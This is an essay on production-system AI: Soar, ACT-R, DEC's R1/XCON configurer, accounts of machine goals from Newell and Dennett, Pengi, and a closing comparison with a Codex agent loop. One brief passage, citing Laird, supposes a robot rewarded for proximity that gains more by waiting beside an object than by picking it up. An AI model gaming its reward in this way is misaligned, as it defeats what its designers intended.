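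The same rules for handling ties produce different searches depending on what Soar knows. If Soar can tell only whether it has reached the goal, it follows one line of moves as deep as it can before trying another. If it knows that an opponent makes every other move, it chooses the best move for each side in turn, as a simple game-playing program would. A rule that limits how far ahead Soar looks can be added to any of these searches without changing the other rules.

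In the eight puzzle, means-ends analysis takes one rule, which marks an operator as best if it would move a tile into its desired cell. In the recorded run, this rule settles the first move without an impasse. At the second position, no move would put a tile in its desired cell, so the rule does not apply and Soar reaches a tie. According to the paper, the rule will sometimes choose a wrong move.

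Soar also has a general response when an operator can't be applied in the current state: it looks for a state in which it can. In the OPS5 monkey program, a rule had to create the goal of moving the ladder. In Soar, the monkey could select the operator for grabbing the bananas, fail to apply it, and then search in a substate for a position from which grabbing would work, which would lead it to the ladder.

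Newell and colleagues list about thirty methods that some version of Soar had reproduced, although a few, such as solving a problem by analogy with an easier one, had worked on only a single task. This is good evidence that one system can behave in all these ways. The word "directly" is harder to defend, because Newell and colleagues themselves say that a method needs two sorts of knowledge. The first describes the task, such as the fact that a certain state has a higher score. The second connects that description to action, such as a rule that Soar should prefer an operator leading to a higher score. The first doesn't imply what to do, and a person had to write the second. Soar was also well suited to these methods because they are all forms of search through states, which is how it treats every task. Still, nobody had to assemble the facts, the rules and Soar's search into a procedure for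 each method.

### What people still had to write

Lehman and colleagues put the general point as a formula, "BEHAVIOR = ARCHITECTURE x CONTENT." An architecture with no content does nothing.

The 1987 version of Soar came with 52 default productions that applied to every task. Without them, or other knowledge in their place, Soar could run into impasses endlessly. They made Soar return to the previous state after a failure and kept it from trying an operator twice on the same state. When candidates tied, the productions proposed evaluating them. If no rule could evaluate a candidate, they had Soar try it in simulation. If the candidates were still tied after all the evaluations, the productions marked them as indifferent so that work could continue. They also stopped the program when it was stuck at the top level with nothing left to reject. Much of what happens after the tie in the blocks-world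 example therefore depends on rules like these, which a person wrote once and any later task could reuse or override.

The rest was specific to the task. The eight puzzle took seven productions: four to set up the problem and recognize success, one to propose moves, and two to carry them out. With these and the default rules, Soar would search without focus until it found a solution. Two more productions guided the search, the means-ends rule and one that discouraged undoing the last move.

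How people described the task affected what Soar could learn from it. Newell and colleagues had Soar learn 35 move sequences for a tile puzzle, each of which puts the next tile in place and leaves the earlier ones where they belong. Soar needed 112 productions to store the whole set when they represented the puzzle as a grid of tile numbers. It needed 61 when they represented how tiles lie relative to one another and to their proper cells, and added a test for partial progress. The researchers, not Soar, found this second description. It let Soar ignore a tile's number and absolute position, so a rule learned in one corner also worked in another.

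In 1987, Soar's developers acknowledged that it still lacked several abilities, including deliberate planning, picking up new tasks automatically, devising new representations and interacting with an external environment. By 2022, Soar had long been connected to robots and simulators, and Laird describes planning as arising when an agent looks ahead in a substate.

### ACT-R: one rule at a time, chosen by its record

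ACT-R, developed by the psychologist John Anderson and his colleagues, stayed closer to OPS5's cycle than Soar did. Laird (2022) explains in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* that ACT-R is mainly for modelling human behaviour, whereas Soar is mainly for building capable agents. ACT-R fires one production per cycle, and in models of people each cycle represents about 50 milliseconds.

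An ACT-R rule can't read a large shared memory. It reads a small, fixed set of buffers, each of which holds a single structure of facts. One buffer holds the current goal, another holds an intermediate result, and others connect to perception, movement and long-term memory. If a rule needs a fact that is in none of them, an earlier rule has to request it from long-term memory, which returns one item at a time. (ACT-R calls these structures "chunks", which have nothing to do with the rules that Soar's chunking creates.)

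When several rules match, ACT-R chooses according to how well each matches and to its utility, a number that estimates how much reward follows when the rule fires. A reward updates the utility of every rule that has fired since the last reward. This is a form of temporal-difference learning, in which a system repeatedly corrects a prediction by its error. The basic update is:

U(new) = U(old) + α × (R − U(old))

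Here U is the utility, R is the reward credited to the rule, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. If a rule has a utility of 5 and α is 0.2, a credited reward of 10 raises its utility to 6, and a second reward of 10 raises it to 6.8. ACT-R gives a rule less credit the longer before the reward it fired.

ACT-R also adds random noise to the utilities before it compares them, so the rule with the highest utility usually fires, but not always. The standard formula for the probability that rule i wins is:

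P(i) = e^(U(i)/t) / Σ e^(U(j)/t)

The sum runs over all the rules that match, and t grows with the amount of noise. If two rules have values of 10 and 8, the higher-valued rule is chosen about 88 percent of the time when t is 1, and about 62 percent of the time when t is 4. The noise occasionally lets a rule with a poor record fire, which gives that record a chance to improve. It also makes a model's behavior vary from trial to trial, as people's behavior does.

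A Soar programmer can state a reason for a choice in an evaluation rule. ACT-R chooses among matching rules by comparing numbers that no rule can read or directly change. Soar has also adopted numeric preferences that it adjusts after rewards, but it uses them only when the other preferences leave the choice open. A robot can therefore learn by trial and error how fast to approach an object, while an ordinary rule prevents collisions from the start.

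Soar and ACT-R can both compute rewards with rules, but someone still has to decide what deserves a reward. Laird points out that a novel task may require new reward rules.

ACT-R learns new productions too. If two rules fire one after the other, it can merge them into one rule that does what both did. If the first rule only fetched a fact that the second one used, the merged rule no longer has to fetch it. The new rule starts with a low utility, which rises each time ACT-R forms the rule again, so it replaces the original pair only after practice. Soar can use a chunk as soon as it forms, which is an advantage in an agent but not necessarily in a model of a person. Laird reports that researchers who tried to match human learning closely in Soar had to change it so that it learned a rule several times before using it.

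### Should a system remember its goals perfectly?

The goal buffer holds one goal. If a rule replaces it with a subgoal, the old goal goes into long-term memory, as the contents of any buffer do when ACT-R clears it. To resume the old goal, a rule has to request it by a partial description. Which memory ACT-R retrieves depends on how well each one fits the description, what else is in the buffers, noise, and activation, a number that reflects how recently and how often ACT-R has used the memory. ACT-R does not retrieve a goal whose activation has fallen too low, and it may retrieve a similar goal with higher activation instead of the one requested.

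OPS5 and Soar have no such problem. In OPS5, an old goal stays in working memory. The 1987 version of Soar kept its goals in a stack, with each subgoal below the goal it served. When a subgoal ended, Soar resumed the goal above it exactly where it had left off, however long the interruption. Newell and colleagues acknowledged that a real machine has limited memory but assumed that this would not be a problem.

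Such a stack is a doubtful theory of human memory. People who are interrupted during a task often lose their place, repeat a step or forget why they came into the room. A modeller who used a perfect stack would have to add a separate mechanism to produce these errors. If goals are memories like any others, the errors follow from whatever makes people forget facts. Laird argues more generally that Soar's unlimited working memory makes complex agents easier to build but is less likely to reproduce how people manage short-term memory.

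ACT-R's realism has drawbacks. Its rules have to use cycles to store and retrieve intermediate results that Soar would keep, and people who build practical systems with it often add task-specific buffers. Hierarchies of subgoals and reasoning about one's own reasoning are also harder to achieve, because ACT-R has no impasses to trigger them. Laird imagines a compromise with Soar's operators, a small working memory and one additional buffer to describe an impasse. He leaves open whether a single level of substate would be enough for the planning that Soar can do.

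## What did these systems achieve in real use?

R1, an expert system that Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) later called XCON, configured computers for DEC. This was commercial work, unlike toy tasks such as the blocks world and the eight puzzle. R1 fired rules about a thousand times to configure an average order. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who wrote R1, published detailed records of its runs, including its mistakes.

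DEC let customers put together a VAX-11/780 computer from about 420 components, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. Someone had to check each order, add any missing parts and work out where everything went, down to the cables. R1 took the list of parts, usually about 90, and drew diagrams for the technicians who assembled the machine. McDermott recounts in *The Formative Years* that DEC had tried and failed several times to write a program for this. He attributes the failures to the amount of specific knowledge the task requires, which ordinary programming tools handle badly.

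### How R1 kept to one subtask

*R1* (McDermott, 1980) describes a version of the system with 772 rules, written in OPS4, the forerunner of OPS5. Of these rules, 106 only produced the diagrams. The other 666 covered six main subtasks: checking the order, filling the main cabinets, filling the expansion cabinets, adding panels, laying out the floor and choosing cables. Each subtask broke down into smaller ones.

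R1 kept an entry in working memory for every subtask it had begun, recording the subtask's name, whether it was active, and how recently it had become active. McDermott calls these entries context symbols, a term unrelated to a language model's context. Every configuration rule required at least that a particular subtask was active and that no other subtask had become active more recently. When a new subtask was needed, a rule added a symbol for it, and the rules for the old subtask could not match again until another rule marked the new one inactive.

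R1's rules tested for the newest subtask themselves, so they didn't need the interpreter to favor it. In OPS5, a programmer can get much the same effect from MEA, a conflict-resolution strategy that favors rules for the newest goal. R1 did depend on OPS4 to favor an instantiation that matched all the elements another matched and at least one more. Each subtask had a closing rule whose only conditions were the two about the context symbol, so it fired only when no other rule for that subtask could.

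McDermott prints four of R1's nine rules for assigning power supplies, which can be applied to a situation made up for this report. Suppose R1 has just put a unibus adaptor (a part that connects peripheral devices) in a cabinet, and the order includes neither a power supply for the adaptor nor the special regulator the adaptor needs.

| Cycle | Rules that match, apart from the closing rule | Rule that fires |
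|---|---|---|
| 1 | add a power supply to the order | add a power supply to the order |
| 2 | install the supply; add a regulator to the order | add a regulator to the order |
| 3 | install the supply; install the supply with the regulator | install the supply with the regulator |
| 4 | none | the closing rule |

In cycles 2 and 3, the plain rule for installing a supply matches, but R1 instead fires a rule written for the special case of a unibus adaptor. If the part were not a unibus adaptor, the plain rule would fire in cycle 2, and R1 would leave the subtask one cycle sooner. In McDermott's recorded run on an order of 142 components, R1 entered this subtask six times, once right after adding unibus adaptors, and then went back to filling cabinets. The whole run took 1,591 rule firings.

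R1 had very little information about what its subtasks were for. It recognized 84 subtask names, not counting those for output, and McDermott says these were symbols with no description attached. He had expected to write rules that checked whether a subtask had achieved its goal, but he did not need them. When no rule for a subtask matched, R1 had done everything it could on that subtask and moved on. When his group rewrote R1 in OPS5 in 1980, they removed about 100 rules meant to test for success.

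This worked because McDermott and the experts had made sure that R1 would complete a subtask correctly if it did everything it could in that subtask. If a rule was missing, R1 could move on before the subtask was finished, and it had no description of the finished job to check the result against.

### Why R1 rarely had to search

R1 could nearly always determine its next step without trying several, a method McDermott calls Match. He had assumed that it would try a partial solution, test it and go back if it failed, as programs for tasks with many constraints usually do.

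Match requires that the information available at each step be enough to determine an acceptable choice, and that the decisions can be ordered so that each one affects only those not yet made. For example, R1 assigned "slave" tape drives to master drives before it connected the masters and the disk drives to the machine, because the number of masters helped determine how many connections it needed. If it had made the connections first, it might have had to undo some of them.

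People who did the same job did backtrack, according to McDermott. Novices often made decisions in the wrong order or failed to keep information they would need later, and experienced configurers also backtracked, though less. People tended to assume an order was fine until they ran into a problem, whereas R1 checked for missing parts and mismatched voltages in its first subtask. This added work when an order had nothing wrong, but it prevented problems that would have invalidated earlier decisions.

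R1 did need search for one subtask, which was to fit circuit boards into boxes with limited space and power, in a sequence as close as possible to the ideal one. This is a form of bin packing, the problem of fitting items of different sizes into containers. McDermott knew of no way to solve it without search, other than looking up the answer in a table. R1 first tried the ideal sequence if there seemed to be enough room. If that failed, it allowed small departures from the sequence, then larger ones, and finally added another box to the order and started the subtask again.

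In 20 sample runs, R1 found an acceptable arrangement on the first attempt for 18 orders. The other two took three attempts each, and each failed attempt used about 281 rule firings. As a result, orders of nearly the same size could take very different numbers of firings. Excluding output, R1 configured an order with 97 components in 877 firings and one with 99 in 1,622.

R1 followed a single path, but it could have taken many others. McDermott counted how many different rules fired directly after any given rule in the 20 runs. The average was about two, and he guessed that the true figure was about three, since many rules for unusual cases had not fired. Over 800 or so steps, that allows an enormous number of possible sequences. R1 stayed on a good one because people had supplied the order of the subtasks and the conditions for each step.

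Dick Caruso, a DEC engineer, had already divided the task into subtasks before McDermott began. The experts could describe this structure easily, but they had much more trouble thinking of exceptions. When McDermott pressed them for anything they had left out, they would assure him there was nothing more. Then R1 would produce a configuration that made no sense to them, and they would point out a missing condition that now seemed obvious. He usually fixed such an error by finding the rule responsible, copying it and adding a condition to the copy.

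### Orders, rules and errors

After a successful demonstration in April 1979, McDermott guessed that R1 had about half the knowledge it needed. By the end of September, the number of rules had tripled. Most of the added knowledge dealt with special situations. In 20 sample runs, about a third of the rules fired on every order and another third didn't fire at all.

DEC then tested R1 on 50 recent orders, with six experts checking its work for an hour or more per order. They found 12 mistakes, 10 of which involved finer detail than human configurers worked out in advance. McDermott corrected the rules, and R1 began regular use in January 1980. It had configured more than 500 orders by June, according to McDermott's shorter paper, also called *R1* (1980).

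The 1986 figures below come from *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a set of lecture notes from Middlesex University. The 1987 figures come from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987).

| Date | Number of rules | Record |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 | simple orders correct, many mistakes on complex ones |
| October and November 1979 | about 750 | 12 mistakes in 50 orders |
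| April 1980 | 772 | nine unacceptable configurations in more than 300 orders |
| May to December 1980 | about 500 after the rewrite, then 850 | problem reports on about 40% of orders |
| 1986 | not given | 80,000 orders so far, 95–98% accuracy |
| 1987 | 6,200 | satisfactory performance, about half the rules changing every year |

The two records from 1980 are hard to reconcile. R1 failed on nine of 300 orders, or 3 percent, but over the rest of the year DEC's plants reported problems on 40 percent. R1 didn't cause all of these problems. The reports fell about evenly into five groups: wrong component data, wrong rules, missing rules, errors in the order as entered, and misunderstandings by the person reporting. If each order had at most one report, wrong or missing rules affected about 16 percent of orders and wrong component data another 8 percent, which together is still far more than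 3 percent. In the meantime R1 had been rewritten, its orders had become more complex, and more plants were using it. Any of these changes might explain part of the gap. McDermott's explanation is that R1 had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders when it passed its test.

Notes from Middlesex University also give an estimate that R1 saved DEC $25 million a year. They don't explain how it was calculated, so it is weaker evidence than McDermott's run records. DEC's continued use of the program for years is still good evidence that a production system could do long, varied work reliably enough to be worth the expense. It is not evidence that the program could have corrected itself, because people found the errors and wrote the new rules.

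### Changing what R1 was trying to do

In July 1980, a plant manager complained that R1 kept adding missing parts to incomplete orders. This surprised McDermott, because adding them was one of the main reasons for building R1. But about one in five orders that plants received were incomplete. Plants assembled what they could and asked the customer about the rest, so they couldn't use a diagram that included parts nobody had bought.

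The developers solved this by having R1 configure such orders twice. On the first pass it noted which parts needed something that was missing, and on the second it left those parts out. The change took about 50 rules and less than a month of one person's work. R1 had pursued its given goal quite successfully, but it had no way to detect that people at the plant wanted something else.

R1 also had trouble with unusual customer requirements. DEC sometimes sold a large number of almost identical systems to one customer and wanted to adapt the configuration to that customer's needs. R1 couldn't accept such instructions at first, so the developers added about 100 rules that let it take commands as part of its input. McDermott and Steele's *Extending a Knowledge-Based System to Deal with Ad Hoc Constraints* describes how these rules take control when a command becomes relevant, extend the configuration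 as the command specifies, and then return control to the ordinary rules.

The ordinary rules changed little. Since every rule read the same working memory, a new rule could change an entry there and the old ones would continue from the changed configuration. This is a more practical version of changing the colour in the store goal of the OPS5 example. A user could redirect R1 with a new command, but only if someone had written rules for that kind of command.

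In late 1980, the group at Carnegie Mellon also gave R1 a better way to arrange cabinets in a room. R1 had previously assumed an indefinitely long room and put everything in a line, so it could not determine some cable lengths. The new version accepted a description of the room and searched for a layout that met the customer's constraints. The claim that R1 hardly searched therefore fits its original task better than the larger job DEC gave it later.

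### The cost of keeping 6,200 rules correct

The first version of R1 took less than a year of one person's work. DEC then set up a group of 12 people to look after the program, five of whom maintained and extended the rules. New members needed about three months to become proficient in OPS5.

In his early papers, McDermott was optimistic about maintaining R1. He wrote that changing a rule had few side effects, and that these mostly stayed within one subtask. Adding the rules for incomplete orders and customer commands required almost no change to the existing ones. But he had also noticed that adding rules one at a time left the program convoluted, with several rules where a single general one would do. The 1980 rewrite removed about 150 rules by simplifying and generalizing, and McDermott expected R1 to need at least one more rewrite.

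Soloway and colleagues reported that after seven years XCON still performed satisfactorily but was getting harder to change. About half of its 6,200 rules changed every year. According to Wright (1993), the most serious drawback to emerge after XCON's deployment was the effort of keeping the rules current, consistent and valid. He cites DEC's estimate that 40 to 50 percent of the product knowledge changed each year.

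A conventional program containing the same facts would also have needed changes whenever DEC changed its products, but R1's design probably made the work harder. A general rule fired only if no special case took precedence, so a programmer had to know the other rules in that subtask to predict when it would fire. It might be easy to add a special case but not to change a rule that dozens of them relied on. McDermott's claim and the later complaints can both be right, because he was mostly adding rules to a program he had written himself, while DEC's staff were revising one that many people had extended.

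DEC concluded from seven years of experience that it needed a different language for writing rules, so it developed RIME, which was meant to make maintenance easier, and began writing XCON's successor in it. Middlesex University also notes that XCON eventually needed expensive rewriting.

### R1 rebuilt in Soar

R1-Soar was the Soar group's main attempt at an expert-system task. Newell and colleagues describe the approach as doing the same job as an existing system, in this case R1, with the same knowledge. They list R1 at 3,300 rules. They reproduced about a quarter of what it did, and stopped once they thought they could clearly extend the program to the rest if that seemed worth the effort.

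The comparison helps explain McDermott's Match. Newell and colleagues say that a search becomes a routine procedure when Soar has enough knowledge to choose the correct operator at every step. R1 had that much knowledge on most subtasks. When it didn't, R1 had no general response like Soar's impasses. Its developers wrote search rules for the subtasks where they expected to need search, such as packing the boxes. On other subtasks, gaps in R1's knowledge led to mistakes in the diagrams.

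Newell and colleagues found that different parts of R1-Soar's task led it to use different weak methods. This extends their evidence from the eight puzzle to a more realistic task. But R1-Soar was a research program covering a quarter of the job, and its developers copied much of its knowledge from R1. They never had to keep it up to date with DEC's catalogue, so it offers no evidence about whether Soar would have made XCON cheaper to maintain.

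Unlike R1, R1-Soar could also learn, through chunking. This might have reduced the number of rules people had to write, but each chunk is another rule for the interpreter to match. McDermott states that OPS4's time per cycle was essentially independent of the number of rules, which is more optimistic than Forgy's worst case for Rete. DEC's programmers could decide whether a special case was worth another rule, but Soar adds chunks automatically, even if the steps they save later don't justify the extra matching.

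## In what sense did these systems pursue goals?

R1 configured thousands of computers without any description of what a finished subtask looked like. One person might conclude that a program can pursue a goal without representing it, and another that R1 had no goals and only applied rules. A test of behaviour can narrow this disagreement. It has four parts:

- Starting point: begin from a different situation. The system should still reach the outcome, by other steps if necessary.
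- Disturbance: interfere partway through. The system should recover and still reach the outcome.
- Change: replace the goal and leave everything else alone. The system should head for the new outcome.
- Removal: take the goal away. The system should stop working toward it.

A recording of one successful run fails the starting point and disturbance tests. A marble in a bowl passes both, because it settles at the bottom wherever it starts and however often someone nudges it. The marble fails the change and removal tests, because it has no goal that anyone could replace without replacing the bowl. Some far more capable systems also fail these last two tests.

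### A thermostat in four rules

Sumers and colleagues reprint the thermostat from *Human Problem Solving*. In words, its rules are:

1. If the temperature is between 70 and 72 degrees, stop.
2. If it is below 32, call for repairs and turn on an electric heater.
3. If it is below 70 and the furnace is off, turn the furnace on.
4. If it is above 72 and the furnace is on, turn the furnace off.

Assume that the highest matching rule fires, as in Markov's scheme, and that something runs the rules again after they stop.

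| Temperature | Furnace | What the rules do |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | on | turn the furnace off |
| 75 | off | nothing, so the house has to cool by itself |
| 71 | on or off | stop |
| 60 | off | turn the furnace on |
| 60 | on | nothing, so the furnace keeps running |
| 20 | on or off | call for repairs and turn on the heater |

The thermostat handles different starting points and ordinary disturbances, such as an open window or a person who switches the furnace off on a cold day. But if the furnace breaks while it is on, the temperature falls and rule 3 doesn't match, because the furnace still counts as on. Nothing happens until the house is below freezing. Rule 2 then turns on a heater that could have helped at 69 degrees, and no rule ever turns it off again.

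The thermostat fails on change and removal. Its goal exists only as the numbers 70 and 72 in the rules' conditions, so keeping the house at 60 means editing three of the four rules. A programmer could instead store the desired range in working memory and have the rules compare the temperature with it. The thermostat would then pass on both, because anyone could change or delete that entry without editing the rules. Both versions would run the furnace identically until someone changed or deleted the entry.

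### An OPS5 program and a Soar agent

The OPS5 program that stores a coloured block, traced earlier under LEX and MEA, does well where the thermostat fails. It fetches a different block if the store goal names a different colour, and no rule fires if that goal is absent. It handles different starting points and disturbances poorly.

Suppose memory already holds a result from an earlier search, pointing to a blue block. The rule store-block requires only an active store goal and some result, and it takes precedence over start-search because it also matches the result. The program therefore marks the goal to store a red block as satisfied without looking for one. Store-block also fires if the red block disappears just after the program finds it, because the result element still points to the missing block. A programmer could fix both faults with extra conditions, but as written the program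 has an explicit goal and no way to check whether it has achieved it.

Laird describes a robot that could pass all four parts. One of its rules proposes an operator for moving forward when the robot's goal is to pick up an object and that object is visible, straight ahead, out of reach and unobstructed. The proposal lapses if an obstacle appears or the goal disappears, because the rule checks for both. A goal to pick up a different object would lead to different proposals. Soar reruns its decision procedure after each round of rule firings, so it can drop an operator partway through.

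The robot would pass because of how its programmer wrote the rules. Laird remarks that Soar has no predefined structure for goals. A goal is whatever entry in working memory the agent's rules treat as one, so Soar itself neither passes nor fails the tests of changing or removing the goal. The Soar Manual's blocks-world program has no such entry and fails both. It reaches the tower from any arrangement of the blocks, but only by random moves. The tests of varying the starting point and disturbing the system therefore show whether a system reaches an outcome, but not how directly.

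### Newell's knowledge level

Engineers can describe one computer as voltages in circuits, as bits in registers, or as a program that manipulates symbols. In *The Knowledge Level*, Newell (1980) proposed another level above the program. At this level the system is an agent with a body, possible actions, knowledge and goals. A goal is knowledge of a state of affairs that the agent tries to bring about. One law, the principle of rationality, connects these parts: if an agent knows that an action would lead to one of its goals, it selects that action.

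Newell defines knowledge as whatever an observer can attribute to an agent so that the principle of rationality yields the agent's behaviour. The observer needs to know the agent's goals and what it can find out about its surroundings, but not how the agent works inside. Goals are internal, but Newell thinks they are stable enough to infer from behaviour.

By this definition, the thermostat has the goal of keeping the house between 70 and 72 degrees, and it knows that the furnace produces heat. This description predicts most of the table above, but not what happens after the furnace breaks. An agent that knew about the heater and wanted a warm house would turn the heater on long before the temperature fell to 32 degrees. An observer could account for the delay by saying the thermostat doesn't know what the heater is for, but the description explains less the more often it needs such adjustments.

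Newell expected gaps of this kind and called the knowledge level radically incomplete. He added principles, such as that an agent with two goals prefers an action that serves both, but argued that no set of principles could settle every case. He illustrated this with Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?*, in which a princess must direct her lover to one of two doors. One door hides a tiger, and the other hides a woman he would have to marry. Even someone who knew everything the princess knew and wanted could not deduce which door she chose.

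The OPS5 example has the same kind of gap. The program has one goal to log signals and another to store a block, and it can achieve both. The principle of rationality doesn't determine which comes first, so the order depends on LEX or MEA. If the signals never stop, the order determines whether the program ever stores the block. An observer has to read the program to predict this.

In Newell's account, a program can have a goal without having a goal symbol. He writes that a goal corresponds, in the program, to data structures and the processes that use them. These hold a description of the desired state, the fact that the agent desires it, and related information, such as useful methods and earlier attempts. They may be scattered through the program. An OPS5 goal element has no effect without rules that test for it, so it is only part of a goal in Newell's sense. The numbers in the thermostat's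 conditions could also be part of a goal.

### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed a similar idea in the 1970s. Someone playing against a chess computer could try to predict its moves from its physics or its program, but in practice it is easier to assume that the computer wants to win, has beliefs about the position, and will do what is sensible given both. Dennett called this the intentional stance. He counted anything whose behaviour can be reliably predicted this way as an intentional system, whether or not it contains a symbol for the goal.

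Newell thought that he and Dennett were describing the same class of systems, and that rationality played the same part in both accounts. They differed over what makes the description true. Newell held that the knowledge level exists in the world, like the level of circuits, whereas he read Dennett as treating the intentional stance as something the observer adopts.

One objection is that this attributes goals to too many things. Dennett was willing to take the intentional stance toward a thermostat, and it is not obvious why the marble should not qualify too. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* offers a "unity condition". An animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to different sensory inputs, and no single chemical or mechanical explanation covers just those cases. Saying that the animal wants food groups together behaviour that would otherwise look unrelated. Gravity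 and the shape of the bowl already explain everything the marble does, so attributing to it a desire to be at the bottom adds nothing. Attributing a goal to the thermostat helps only slightly more, because a person can read its four rules faster than they can work out its goal. R1 had hundreds of rules, and "it is trying to fill the cabinets" summarized many of them.

Another objection is that goals might exist only for observers who can't predict behavior from physics alone. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* reproduces Dennett's thought experiment about beings who could predict the movements of everyone on Wall Street, particle by particle, without treating anyone as having beliefs. If people are not believers from that point of view, then being a believer is not objective. But suppose such a being had computed every step of the OPS5 program's search for a red block. It would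 need a new calculation to learn what would happen if the goal in the store specified blue, whereas someone who knew how the program used its goal could answer immediately. The program's outcome depends on its goal whether or not an observer notices.

### Pengi, which had no plans

*Situated Activity* (Spector) describes Pengo, a video game in which the player steers a penguin through a maze of ice blocks. Bees chase the penguin and kill it if they get close enough, and both sides can kick the blocks to make them slide. Philip Agre and David Chapman, then graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote a program that plays the game. *Pengi* (Agre and Chapman, 1987) says that the program carries on "complex, apparently planful activity" without explicit models of the world.

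Pengi's best trick takes two kicks. Agre (1988), in *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, explains how it works when no ice block is in line with a bee:

1. Pengi finds a block that would slide into line with the bee if a second block stopped it.
2. It checks that the path is clear and kicks the block, which slides until it hits the second one and stops dead.
3. It now sees a block in line with a bee, so it moves the penguin behind the block and kicks.

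Pengi makes the second kick because a block is lined up with a bee, no matter how the block got there, whereas a conventional planning program would make it because it was the next step in its plan. If the bee flies off or another bee knocks the stopping block away, Pengi chooses whatever is best in the new situation. It often drops a manoeuvre when a better opportunity arises, and may return to the manoeuvre later.

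Agre compares this to difference reduction, the problem-solving method that Newell, Shaw and Simon described in 1960. Their program compared the current state with the goal, applied an operator to reduce the difference, and repeated this in simulation. Pengi reduces differences by acting in the game. Each kick removes one obstacle to killing the bee, and Pengi needs no record of the order of steps because the state of the board determines which step comes next.

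Pengi's central circuit is combinational logic, meaning that its output depends only on its present inputs. Its visual system, however, provides some memory by keeping markers on a few important things, such as a block that is still sliding. In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman (1989) therefore says it is a mistake to call Pengi reactive, since it may act differently on identical sensor readings. As in OPS5, the system has memory even though the part that chooses the action retains nothing.

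Pengi does much better than the thermostat on starting point and disturbance. It also meets the unity condition, because it kills bees by different means in different positions. But it fails on change and removal. It has no "kill bees" entry, so making it protect the bees would mean redesigning the circuit. A system can evidently pursue an outcome flexibly without a goal symbol, but the symbol makes it possible to redirect the system without rebuilding it.

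Even then, the replaceable part can be outside the program. Chapman's Blockhead, a simpler relative of Pengi with a circuit of 152 gates, copies a stack of labelled blocks. It starts at the bottom of the rightmost stack, which serves as the model, finds another block with the same label, clears away anything on top of that block and puts it in place. Then it moves its marker up the model and repeats until it reaches empty space. Anyone can give Blockhead a new goal by putting a different stack on the right. Taking the model away before the run doesn't leave Blockhead without a goal, because the next stack to the left becomes the rightmost and Blockhead copies that one.

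### Three things that can emerge

People sometimes say of systems like these that the goal "emerged". They may mean any of three claims:

- Pursuit emerges. The system works toward an outcome although no single rule contains the course of action.
- Subgoals emerge. While it runs, the system takes on intermediate goals that nobody listed in advance.
- A final goal emerges. The system pursues an outcome that nobody supplied and that serves no goal anyone did supply.

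The pursuit of a goal emerges from a series of actions in all of these systems except perhaps the thermostat, which needs only one action at a time. No rule in the monkey program contains the whole route to the bananas, and no single part of Pengi contains the whole sequence of two kicks.

Subgoals can be emergent to different degrees. The monkey's subgoals appear only when the situation calls for them, but a programmer wrote a rule for each kind. Soar goes further, because the architecture creates a substate whenever the agent reaches an impasse, where its available knowledge runs out, including in places the programmer didn't expect. Laird gives the example of a robot that selects an operator to fetch something but has no rule that carries it out directly. In the resulting substate, the robot may select operators to find the object, go to it and pick it up, and some of these lead to further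 substates. This breakdown depends on what the agent knows at each impasse, not on a stored breakdown or a fixed sequence of steps. People still have to supply rules that propose such operators in response to an impasse, but they don't have to list the subgoals of a particular run.

People supplied the final goals of all the systems described so far. Soar's designers put the goal of solving the eight puzzle into its memory, DEC told R1 what to configure, and Pengi's designers built it to play one game. Reinforcement learning is a possible source of new final goals, but in Soar it relies on rewards created by rules that programmers write. Laird notes that Soar has no built-in reward, although researchers have tried a version with intrinsic reward based on a theory of emotional appraisal.

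These systems can, however, pursue something nobody intended. If a programmer leaves the goal condition out of find-colored-block, an observer who didn't know about the mistake might say that the program's goal was to catalogue blocks. Laird also mentions rewarding a robot according to its distance from the object it should pick up, and warns that this could cause problems. A robot rewarded at every step for being close, for instance, could gain more by waiting beside the object than by picking it up. In both cases, people wrote something other than what they meant, and the unintended goal can be traced to what they wrote.

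### Whose goal was it?

A sceptic can accept all of this and still say that the programmer pursued the goal while the program only carried it out. There is good evidence for this view. Experts at DEC supplied R1's order of subtasks. Agre says that he and Chapman foresaw the two-kick trick when they built Pengi's circuitry. Newell writes that if a program lacks the knowledge to choose some action, but chooses it after a programmer rearranges the program, new knowledge has probably come in "from the mind of the programmer".

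The usual reply concerns situations the author did not foresee. Chapman calculates that the 45 blocks in his example can be arranged in about 10^56 ways and claims that Blockhead acts correctly in every one. Nobody could run all of these, so the claim depends on the procedure working for any arrangement. Chapman can't have considered more than a few arrangements, but he foresaw a way of handling any of them. R1's developers also can't have thought of each customer's configuration beforehand.

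The programmer's goal and the program's can also differ. After McDermott's group had agreed that R1 should stop adding missing parts to some orders, R1 would have kept adding them until someone wrote new rules, even though nobody at the plant or in the group wanted that outcome any more. A sceptic can say that R1 was carrying out an earlier wish, like a posted letter that arrives after its writer has changed their mind, but R1, unlike a letter, would have adapted what it did to each new order.

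The sceptic is right about where these goals came from, but that doesn't settle whether the programs had them. A soldier still has an objective when an officer assigned it. This reply is stronger for systems that can handle a wider range of unforeseen conditions, and that range varies a great deal. Blockhead copes with any arrangement of its blocks but can only copy stacks. Chapman concedes that Pengi can't recognise some kinds of novel situation and doesn't improve with practice. A sceptic might also insist that having a goal means caring whether one achieves it. None of the four parts of the test measures that, and neither Newell's definition nor Dennett's requires it.

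## How closely does a language model agent loop match the cycle?

An agent loop shares the outline of the recognize-act cycle but divides the work differently. OPS5 has separate, readable parts for matching, choosing and acting, whereas an agent loop does most of this inside a neural network, a large set of numbers (its weights) adjusted during training.

### One request in Codex

Bolin follows Codex through a request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project to its readers:

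1. The harness assembles the context as a list of items. A system message, definitions of the available tools and general instructions come first. Then come the rules about which folders the model's commands may change, any standing instructions from the user, the current folder, and finally the request.
2. The harness calls the model, which returns some reasoning and a request to run a command that prints the README.
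3. The harness runs the command.
4. It adds the reasoning, the command and the command's output to the end of the list, and calls the model again with the whole list.
5. This continues until the model returns a message with no tool request, such as a report that the diagram is in place. Codex shows the user the message and waits.

The product of the run is the changed file, which is also a second store of information besides the context. The model can't read the file directly, but it can request a command that prints it.

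### Where the pattern came from

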